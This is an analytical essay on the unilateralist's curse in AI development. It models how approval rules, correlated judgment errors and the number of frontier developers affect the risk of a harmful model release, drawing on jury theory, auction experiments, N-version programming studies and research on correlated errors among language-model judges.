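The same calculation applies to security rules. A rule that two engineers must unlock the weights together is equivalent to two required approvals, with a 2.5% risk, only if exactly two engineers hold keys. With four key holders, the chance that at least two of them err is 12.1%, and with ten it is 48.7%. Engineers are presumably much less likely to leak weights than these figures assume, but at any error rate a two-person rule becomes weaker as more people get keys.

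### The effective number of unilateral actors

To compare arrangements with different rules, we can ask how many independent people, each able to act alone, would produce the same risk. This is the effective number of unilateral actors. Solving P = 1 − (1 − p)^N for N gives:

effective number = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a project with three required approvals, P is 0.4% and the effective number is about 0.02. It would take about 43 such projects, all deciding independently, to create as much risk as one person who can act alone.

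The table uses an error rate of 15.9% throughout. In the last column, the action is good, with a value of +1, and each person wrongly rejects it at that rate.

| Arrangement | Harmful action goes ahead | Effective number | Good action is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 15.9% | 1 | 15.9% |
| Five laboratories, one decider each | 57.8% | 5 | 0.01% |
| Five laboratories, two approvals each | 12.0% | 0.74 | 0.2% |
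| Five laboratories, three approvals each | 2.0% | 0.12 | 1.1% |
| One project, two votes out of three | 6.8% | 0.40 | 6.8% |
| One project, three votes out of five | 3.1% | 0.18 | 3.1% |
| One project, three required approvals | 0.4% | 0.02 | 40.4% |

Five laboratories that each require two approvals are slightly safer than a merged project with a single director, and they block far fewer good actions. They also rely on ten people's judgment instead of one person's, so this result depends heavily on those ten not making the same mistakes.

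Separate organisations can also use the voting rules in the table. If five laboratories agreed that none would release a model until three had voted for it, and kept to the agreement, their risk would be 3.1%, the same as for a project with a board of five. Bostrom and colleagues give a precedent from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference the following February, which produced guidelines with broad support.

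They also warn that a vote among those able to take an action may be skewed, because it leaves out people who judged the action a bad idea long ago and so never developed the means to take it. A vote among AI laboratories would similarly exclude anyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build. The voters could then err much more often than equally informed outsiders, and their errors would tend to be in the same direction.

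Effective numbers can be added when the routes are independent and share no people. Suppose a project with three required approvals also has twelve engineers who could leak the weights, each with a 0.1% chance of wrongly doing so. The official procedure contributes 0.02 and the engineers contribute 0.07, giving a total effective number of about 0.09 and an overall risk of 1.6%. Leaks would account for about three-quarters of that risk, so a fourth approval would barely reduce the overall risk.

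In the invented laboratory from the previous section, several routes share people. For simplicity, we assume that everyone, including the engineers, has the 15.9% error rate, and we treat the safety committee as one person. At first the chief executive, a majority of the five-member board, or any of four engineers can publish the weights. The risk is 59.2% and the effective number is 5.18, a little below the raw count of six because a board majority is less likely to err than one person. After the laboratory abolishes urgent releases and requires two engineers to unlock the weights, the risk falls to 17.0% and the effective number to 1.08. The board is then the only unilateral actor, but most of the remaining risk comes from the six pairs of engineers.

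The effective number of actors also depends on the error rate. Three required approvals count as 0.08 of an actor if each person errs 30% of the time, and as 0.0001 if each errs 1% of the time. A project's figure for one decision therefore doesn't apply to a harder one, where people err more often.

### When the action is good

When three people must all approve an action, at least one of them wrongly objects to a good action 40.4% of the time, which blocks it. Five separate laboratories with one decider each almost never block a good action.

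Blocking an action can do harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the objection that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The documents revealed how hopeless the American position in the Vietnam War was. Most of his colleagues with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among those colleagues would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral action better when it turned out well. They also suggest that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have supported Ellsberg.

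The choice of rule should depend on which mistake is worse. Requiring all three approvals instead of two out of three lowers the chance of approving a harmful proposal by 6.4 percentage points but raises the chance of blocking a good one by 33.7 points. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, the stricter rule is better only if a wrong action is more than 5.3 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If good proposals are nine times as common as harmful ones, a wrong action has to be about 48 times as bad.

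Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus might well pass that test, because it can't be undone. Giving a model a new tool that engineers can remove within minutes probably wouldn't. A project that required three approvals for both decisions would gain little safety from the extra approvals for the tool and would lose a lot of useful work.

A project can reconsider a mistaken refusal later, but allowing this adds some risk. If its leaders resubmitted a harmful release ten times, and three people judged it afresh each time, the chance that it eventually passed would rise from 0.4% to 3.9%.

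### Actors who know that others can act

So far, each actor has decided as if nobody else were involved. But an actor's choice matters only when everyone else holds back, because otherwise the action happens anyway. A careful actor should therefore judge the action on the assumption that all the others considered it and decided against it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in an example where the values of possible actions and the errors in actors' estimates both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If only one actor is able to take an action, they should go ahead whenever they estimate its value to be above 0. If two actors are able to, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four are, each should require an estimate above 1.

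Four actors who follow this advice take an action worth −1 only 8.8% of the time, rather than the 49.9% expected without it. They miss an action worth +1 6.3% of the time. Both error rates are lower than the 15.9% for a single decider. The four count as 0.53 of an actor, although a raw head count would make them look four times as dangerous as one person.

The advice requires actors to know how strong their evidence is. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* looks at actors who have only a favourable or an unfavourable impression. It applies a jury voting model from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998).

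Suppose any one of three scientists could publish a risky paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. All three want the best outcome, and each one's impression is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression puts the chance that the paper is good at 75%. But her choice matters only if the other two stay silent. If they follow their own impressions, their silence means both had unfavourable impressions. The chance that the paper is good then falls to 25%, so she should stay silent too.

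The trouble is that the others can reason in the same way. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, silence says nothing about their impressions, and she should publish after all. The way out is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. There are several here. In the one that the post works out, everyone follows the same strategy: scientists with an unfavourable impression stay silent, and those with a favourable one publish only some of the time. If wrongly publishing and wrongly staying silent are equally bad, the probability w that a scientist with a favourable impression publishes is:

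w = (A − 1) / (r(1 + A) − 1), where A = (r / (1 − r))^(1/(n − 1))

Here n is the number of scientists, r is how often their impressions are right, and any value of w above 1 counts as 1. With 15 scientists and r at 75%, w is about 15%.

| Scientists | Someone publishes a harmful paper, if all follow their own impressions | The same, in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
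| 5 | 76.3% | 43.3% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 42.6% |

In equilibrium, the number of scientists hardly matters once there are at least two. Fifteen scientists have an effective number of 1.9, and adding more would lower that number slightly.

Fifteen scientists in equilibrium still don't decide well. They also fail to publish a good paper 17.7% of the time, so they are wrong 30.2% of the time overall if good and bad papers are equally common. One scientist deciding for the whole group would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote of all fifteen only 1.7% of the time. The results depend on how cautious the scientists are. If each wanted to be at least 70% sure before publishing, the chance of publishing a harmful paper would fall to 12.4%, but they would fail to publish a good one 66.9% of the time.

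Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that this kind of restraint can be stable. If identical actors want the same things and cannot communicate, none of them can improve on the best shared strategy by changing alone. But when that strategy is to act only some of the time, one actor can change how often it acts without making the expected result any worse. A laboratory that stopped holding back would therefore expect no better result from resuming its restraint. If all fifteen scientists stopped holding back, the risk would return to 98.7%.

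### Approvers who rely on each other

The same reasoning makes required approvals less safe. A project in which every official must approve a release is like a jury that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may assume they will, treat that as evidence of guilt, and vote to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that a unanimity rule can therefore lead to many wrongful convictions, and that a larger jury may convict innocent people more often.

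Suppose three officials must all approve a release, good and harmful releases are equally common, and each official's yes-or-no impression is right 84.1% of the time. If the officials regard both kinds of mistake as equally bad, then in equilibrium an official with an unfavourable impression still approves about 27% of the time. A harmful release then has a 5.7% chance of getting through, compared with 0.4% if all three followed their impressions. They would follow their impressions if they thought a wrong release was more than 5.3 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Requiring all three approvals is better than requiring two only above that same ratio, so the rule works as intended only if the officials also consider a wrong release that much worse.

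*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* contrasts this result with Blackstone's maxim that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. Requiring more votes to convict can make wrongful convictions more likely, even though it seems the natural way to follow the maxim.

Relying on others is sometimes sensible. In his reply to the 2016 paper, Armstrong considers a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages exist to find such problems. This works because reviewers at those stages run their own tests, and it would fail if they passed the drug along because others had.

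### What people do in experiments

The evidence on whether people reason this way is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people on jury-style decisions. When conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory fitted individual votes well but group decisions less closely.

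Voting against one's own information doesn't prove that someone has worked out when their vote matters. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa (2012) tested directly whether people work this out. Each participant voted with two computers on whether a ball drawn from a jar was red or blue, and won two dollars if the majority was right. Only the computers could see the ball. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each sometimes voted blue and sometimes red. The participant's vote could change the result only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only when the ball was blue, so the right vote was always blue.

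Even after several rounds, 79% of participants without feedback failed to vote this way, as did 50% of those who received detailed feedback. When other participants could see the computers' votes before voting, only 22% failed to draw the right conclusion. Esponda and Vespa then gave those who had succeeded the original version, with the votes hidden, and 79% of them failed.

Most people, then, could learn from a disagreement they had seen but not from one they had to imagine. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, likewise found that people revise their beliefs less accurately when the new information is hypothetical. In Ward's *Essays in Experimental Economics*, by contrast, many participants handled several versions of the jury problem, though most failed at a less intuitive one. For AI developers, this suggests that publishing the reasons for holding back a model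 would restrain others more than leaving them to infer those reasons from silence.

Auctions are a closer parallel to the curse, because the most optimistic bidder wins. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson in which business students bid on jars that were each worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than a jar was worth.

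Experience helped in Kagel and Levin's own auctions, up to a point:

| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Profit predicted for ideal bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, 3–4 in each auction | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, 6–7 in each auction | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

The experienced bidders had learned to be cautious in small groups but weren't cautious enough against more rivals. Professional bidders from the construction industry also overpaid in experiments of this kind. Real firms may do better when their own money is at stake. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions.

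### Unknown rivals, self-interest and races

An AI developer differs from these bidders in ways that make restraint less likely. An oil company that overestimates a field loses its own money and can learn from the loss, but other people may suffer most of the harm from a developer's mistake.

Self-interest also undermines the argument for holding back. The scientists care only whether the paper appears, so a scientist's own choice doesn't matter if someone else publishes. A company earns revenue only from its own release, so it has a reason to go ahead whatever others do. Suppose this private benefit makes a company willing to release any model whose value to the world it estimates to be above −0.5. The chance that it releases a model worth −1 rises from 15.9% to 30.9%, and the chance that at least one of five such companies does so rises from 57.8% to 84.2%.

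Greater uncertainty can have the same effect. Armstrong points out that rare disasters leave little data, so experts depend on their models and reach very different conclusions. If the standard deviation of the five companies' errors doubled from 1 to 2, the risk would again be 84.2%, even with no private benefit.

Actors also need to know how many others there are. If ten actors each used the threshold that is right for four, they would take the harmful action 20.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% for four. Kagel and Levin describe early sales of offshore oil leases in which the winners lost money on average when seven or more companies bid, possibly because most leases attracted fewer than six bids and companies had allowed for fewer rivals than they faced. Secret projects and new laboratories would make it similarly hard for an AI developer to know how many others there are.

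The raw count therefore applies when developers ignore one another's judgment, and the equilibrium figures apply when developers share goals and know roughly how many others there are. Running a comparison with both is worthwhile because a merger that looks valuable under the first assumption may add little under the second.

A race can lead even someone who starts out restrained to abandon that restraint. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could start an enormously powerful explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the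 bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

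## Adjust for judgments that go wrong together

If five separate laboratories tend to make the same mistakes, there are fewer than five independent chances that one of them will take a harmful action, so the risk is lower than their number suggests. In a consolidated project where several officials must approve an action, correlated errors raise the risk, because each official will probably miss a mistake that the previous one missed. Assuming that judgments are independent therefore overstates the danger from separate laboratories and understates the danger from a consolidated project.

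### A shared part and a private part

A simple model of correlation splits each actor's error into two parts. One part is the same for everybody, perhaps because they all read the same misleading test result. The other belongs to that actor alone. Write S for the shared part and Eᵢ for the private part of actor i, and let both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The actor's total error is:

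dᵢ = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ

The square roots keep the standard deviation of the total at 1, so an actor judging an action worth −1 has an error rate of 15.9% whatever ρ is. Changing ρ changes how often actors err together.

For any fixed value of S, the errors that remain are independent, and each actor goes wrong with probability:

q = Φ((√ρ × S − 1) / √(1 − ρ))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formulas for independent actors apply again, with q in place of p. The last step is to average the result over all values of S, which requires numerical integration.

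| Correlation (ρ) | Any one of five laboratories acts | Effective number of unilateral actors | Two votes out of three pass it | Three required approvals pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 5.0 | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 49.5% | 4.0 | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 3.1 | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 2.3 | 14.1% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

If errors are independent, the five laboratories are about 145 times as likely to take the harmful action as a project with three required approvals. At a correlation of 0.5, they are about 12 times as likely, and at a correlation of 1, they are equally likely.

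Correlation can't reverse this ranking if each laboratory has a single decider and everyone has the same error rate, p. The chance that at least one actor errs is never below p, and the chance that all of them err is never above it. But the ranking can change when each laboratory requires more than one approval. In the previous section, five laboratories with two required approvals each were slightly safer than one director, with a risk of 12.0% against 15.9%. If the errors of all ten approvers correlate at 0.5, the laboratories' risk rises to 17.9%, and the single director is safer.

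The risk also depends on which approvers share errors. The worst case for separate laboratories is that the two approvers inside each one always agree while the laboratories stay independent of one another, which would raise the risk back to 57.8%.

Most of the danger in a system of required approvals comes from a few bad occasions. At a correlation of 0.5, an official errs 7.9% of the time when S is 0 and 72.1% of the time when S is 2. When S is 2, all three approve the harmful action 37.5% of the time. Roughly nine-tenths of the 3.4% risk comes from occasions when S is above 1.

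More approvals don't help much on those occasions. Five independent approvers would pass a harmful action 0.01% of the time, but at a correlation of 0.5 they pass it 1.5% of the time, a modest improvement on the 3.4% for three. Going from three approvers to five also raises the chance that they block a good action, worth +1, from 32.2% to 41.4%.

Correlation increases the chance of a joint error even more when individual mistakes are rare. If two approvers each err 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 makes a joint error about 13 times as likely as it would be under independence, compared with 2.5 times for approvers who each err 15.9% of the time. Projects would presumably pick careful people for their most dangerous decisions, so calculations that assume independence are least reliable for the decisions where a project would most want to use them.

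### Why the usual formula gives the wrong number

Statisticians often convert N correlated measurements into an equivalent number of independent ones with this formula:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For five actors at a correlation of 0.5, it gives 1.7, while the table gives 3.1. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The formula describes an average. The average of N independent errors has 1/N the variance of a single error, and a correlation of ρ between the errors raises that fraction to (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. So the average of five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 is as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent estimates. The 1.7 figure would be relevant if the laboratories pooled their estimates and acted on the mean.

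When each laboratory can act alone, the risk depends instead on the highest estimate, which depends on how far the estimates spread out. The shared part of the error moves all the estimates up or down together, but the private parts still spread them out. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest of five estimates averages −0.18, down from +0.16 under independence but still well above the true value of −1. Using 1.7 as the number of actors in the formula for independent actors would give a risk of 25.0%, but the true risk is 41.4%.

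The gap widens as the number of laboratories grows. Twenty laboratories at a correlation of 0.5 have a 65.4% chance of taking the harmful action, the same as 6.1 independent actors. The usual formula gives 1.9, and at that correlation it never gives more than 2, however many laboratories there are.

### Juries whose members think alike

Research on juries supports both halves of the result. Condorcet's jury theorem, under which larger groups become more reliable, assumes independent votes. Ladha showed in 1992 that the theorem can still hold when votes are somewhat correlated, provided the average correlation stays below a limit that becomes stricter as the jury grows.

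The effect of correlation depends on how many people have to be right. In *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009) prove that there is a threshold number of correct votes at which correlation makes no difference. Positive correlation makes a verdict less reliable if a correct verdict needs fewer correct votes than this, and more reliable if it needs more. Correlation therefore hurts under required approvals, where one official who judges correctly can stop a harmful action, but helps among five independent laboratories, where all five must judge correctly to stop it.

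The exact size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests, because correlations between pairs don't determine what happens in larger groups. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, considers three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair. The majority could then be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. All three could be wrong together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time, compared with 1.6% if their judgments were independent. The shared-plus-private model picks one point within such a range, and only data on three or more actors at once can show whether that point is right.

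Small groups perform poorly in some versions of the theory. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) models jurors who learn over time but also drift towards consensus. With the paper's baseline settings, a jury of three or five ends up worse than one person who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can do better. This result depends on an assumption that competent people become more prone to groupthink, so it is a reason for caution about small boards, not a measurement of how they perform.

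Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that any common cause of people's votes can make those votes correlated, including evidence they all see and even the temperature of the room. Their example is an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Jurors may reach their verdicts separately and still nearly all get it wrong, and adding jurors who watch the same recording won't help. In an AI project, the shared evidence might be a safety test that a dangerous model passes.

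Talking things over also makes people agree, but it gives them more evidence. Suppose five laboratories with independent errors pooled their estimates and all acted on the average. Their decisions would be perfectly correlated, but the risk would fall from 57.8% to 1.3%, because the average of five estimates is much more accurate than any one of them. If three required approvers pool their estimates before voting, they are more likely to pass a harmful action (4.2%, up from 0.4%) but less likely to block a good one (4.2%, down from 40.4%). A project that mainly fears a disastrous release might therefore ask its approvers to record their judgments before they meet.

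### Programs that failed together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards. The classic test of how often this happens used N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method works very well if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared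 the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests, judging by the statistics Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students hadn't copied from one another, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. For example, several students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one way. Four compared the cosines of angles as if this were the same as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds its numbers. Some parts of the problem seem to have been harder than others and led people to make similar mistakes.

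Knight and Leveson suggest another explanation, which is that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the same is true in AI projects, each round of checks lowers the error rate but makes the remaining errors more correlated, and the last approvers in a long process mostly see proposals whose faults people tend to miss.

The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the results, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the work inaccurately. The experiment refutes the general assumption that separate work produces independent errors, but it can't be used to estimate how strongly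 errors are correlated between AI companies.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again, now that language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. But the models share many errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

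One of their simulations has the same structure as the unilateralist's curse. Up to 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter, and an applicant needs only one yes to get an interview. If 20 firms chose independently, 99.7% of applicants would get at least one interview. With real models, about 80% did. Part of the drop may reflect good judgment, since some applicants were unsuitable for the job.

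Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

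We can also use these results to check the shared-plus-private model. Kohli's reported average correlation of 0.39 is between right-or-wrong results. The correlation ρ between the underlying errors of judgment is higher, because a right-or-wrong score doesn't record how large each error was. With the nine judges' average error rate of 32.5%, a ρ of about 0.59 would produce Kohli's figure. The model then predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on about 50 items and right on about 282. The actual counts were 51 and 290. This is a close fit for such a simple model, although it might fit worse on a different task.

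The correlation seems to be stronger among the newest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their right-or-wrong results correlated at 0.56, which at such a low error rate corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.85. If the five laboratories' judgments were linked that closely, their risk would be 28.3%, and requiring three approvals would let through 8.5% of harmful actions.

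On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the same three models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding weaker models brought more independent judgment to the panel. This made the majority vote most accurate on the safety data, but the three strong models alone did better on the first dataset. A project choosing approvers faces the same trade-off, since an outsider with a different background may be more independent but less well informed.

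Other tests point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures errors in rough numerical estimates, and so comes closest to ρ itself. Estimates from different small models correlated at 0.59.
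- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

None of these studies identifies the cause of the correlation. Similar training data, ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key could each produce it. The studies also measure models' answers to test questions, whereas people decide whether to release a model. The results apply to developers' decisions only to the extent that those people rely on AI advice.

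### Checks that rely on each other

People can also fail together because each one trusts the others. On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with six cruise missiles that still carried nuclear warheads. The next day the bomber flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.

The crews who took the missiles out of storage, moved them and loaded them, and the airmen who flew them, all had duties that should have exposed the mistake. The navigator inspected the missiles under only one wing, and those carried dummy warheads. If four independent checks each missed a live warhead one time in a hundred, all four would miss it one time in 100 million. But the crews seem to have assumed that someone had already checked. We can't estimate a correlation from one accident, particularly one that is famous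 because every check failed. Still, this one shows how a long list of checks can give little more protection than the first check alone.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Guards may be less watchful when they expect colleagues to catch what they miss. Managers who believe the site is safe may take more risks, and each new guard is one more person who could help a thief. The last point also applies to an AI project that gives every additional approver access to the weights, because each person who gains a veto could also leak the weights.

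Requiring several approvals protects much less when officials rely on each other's judgment, even part of the time. Suppose three officials must approve a release, and each wrongly approves a harmful one 15.9% of the time when reviewing it properly. If the second and third each follow the first official's approval half the time, a harmful release gets through 5.3% of the time instead of 0.4%.

Pressure from above can be worse still. *When Consensus Acquits* models a panel of judges who sometimes defer to a dominant member or follow orders, whatever the truth. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is weak evidence, because pressure also produces unanimity. If a project's director could make all three officials approve in one case out of ten, regardless of the merits, harmful proposals would pass 10.4% of the time. Adding a fourth official who answered to the same director would hardly lower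 that rate.

### What links developers, and what links approvers

Several things could push developers towards the same mistakes:

| Possible link between developers | What the studies above measure |
|---|---|
| Staff who change companies and take their beliefs with them | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators who test several companies' models | Nothing |
| Similar methods of training and testing | Shared errors in the resulting models, but not in the companies' decisions |
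| Advice from similar AI models | Shared errors in the models' answers, but not how far leaders rely on them |
| Commercial pressure | Nothing |

A good outside evaluator would make developers more alike by lowering everyone's error rate, but a poor one could reassure them all about the same dangerous model.

Commercial pressure needs separate treatment, because a shared bias towards release also raises p. If private benefits lower each company's threshold for release to −0.5, as in the previous section, and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five releases a harmful model is 64.5%, compared with 41.4% without the pressure. The five companies might look very similar and still be more likely to release a harmful model than five independent ones with no bias.

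There are stronger reasons to expect approvers inside a consolidated project to err together. They answer to the same chain of command, read the same evidence, and probably joined because they believed in the project's mission. Jury theory explains how orders and shared evidence create correlation, but none of the studies here measures it among the approvers of an AI project. If a merger raised their correlation from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk with three required approvals would nearly double, from 3.4% to 6.5%.

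A project can weaken some of these links. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers don't assume that separate designs will fail independently, but look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them. A project could likewise have one approver report to a different institution and commission separate tests, and it could make sure the approvers don't all take advice from the same model.

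### Estimating the correlation from past decisions

An estimate of ρ requires a record of cases that the same actors judged separately and whose right answers later became clear. From the harmful cases, we work out how often each actor approved and how often two actors approved together. For actors with a 15.9% error rate, the model gives these matches:

| Both of two actors err | Correlation of their right-or-wrong results | ρ |
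|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 4.2% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 6.3% | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 9.0% | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 15.9% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two officials judged the same 100 harmful proposals and each wrongly approved 16, including six that both approved. The best estimate of ρ is about 0.5. But if ρ were 0.5, chance could easily put the number of joint errors anywhere from two to eleven, giving estimates of ρ from 0 to nearly 0.9. With 1,000 proposals, the range would narrow to roughly 0.3 to 0.65, but no AI developer has a record of 1,000 releases that turned out to be harmful.

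The available cases are also a biased sample, because when a company holds a model back, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have done harm. Companies often know what their competitors have decided, so when two make similar decisions, one may have copied the other. And if the record of right answers contains errors, actors who judged those cases correctly will appear to have made the same mistake.

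Past decisions may never be enough to estimate how often judges make catastrophic mistakes together. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low, because too many tests would be needed. A correlation estimated from everyday decisions may also be wrong for rare ones. Hossain and colleagues found that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can make a majority vote less reliable even as the average correlation falls.

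Test cases would be a better source than history. A developer or a government could write up old incidents and near misses, disguise them, and give the same files to every approver before they discuss them. People may behave differently when no real release is at stake, but the exercise would produce many more cases with known answers, including some that a careful organisation would have rejected.

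Without such data, it makes sense to run the comparison with a low and a high value of ρ. If ρ is 0.25 for everyone, the five laboratories' risk is 49.5% and the project's is 1.5%, a ratio of about 34 to 1. If ρ is 0.85 for everyone, the risks are 28.3% and 8.5%, a ratio of about 3 to 1. The laboratories and the project should also have separate values, with the higher one for the project.

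## Count the separate developers of 2026

The action counted here is making a model of a given capability publicly available, either by letting anyone sign up to use it or by publishing the weights. Restricted releases don't count. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI isn't counted for that capability because it offered the model only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

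The count also needs a time limit. A developer that is behind today may catch up within months, and if the capability is still dangerous then, that developer's decision matters too.

### How the count grew after GPT-5

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.0. The table uses the same data to show when other developers first released a model that scored at least as high.

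| Developer | First model scoring 150 or more | Score | Days after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | 103 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 155.3 | 182 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1 | 244 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | 256 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, April 2026 | 150.2 | 256 |

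The count was one on the first day, two within four months and at least six within nine months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and GLM-5.1 (April 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, both scored 149.9 and missed the threshold by a tenth of a point. That gap is too small to be meaningful, since the margin of error for GPT-5 alone runs from about 146 to 158. Including both models raises the count to three within four months and at least seven within nine.

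Suppose GPT-5's level of capability had been dangerous, and each developer had erred independently at the 15.9% rate from the earlier examples. The chance of at least one mistaken release would have been 15.9% at first, 40.4% within four months and 70.2% within nine. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 back and nobody else had changed their plans, the public would have waited only 103 days for an equally capable model.

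### Who is at the frontier now

Rankings change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, counted two laboratories with a model scoring above 50 on its Intelligence Index in early June, and six by 17 July. On 3 September, Google's best model ranked tenth, and Google had still not released the flagship it had expected to release in June, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). A count of only the leaders that month would have left Google out, but its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 of the Intelligence Index that autumn.

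PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Three companies are therefore clearly at the frontier at the end of 2026.

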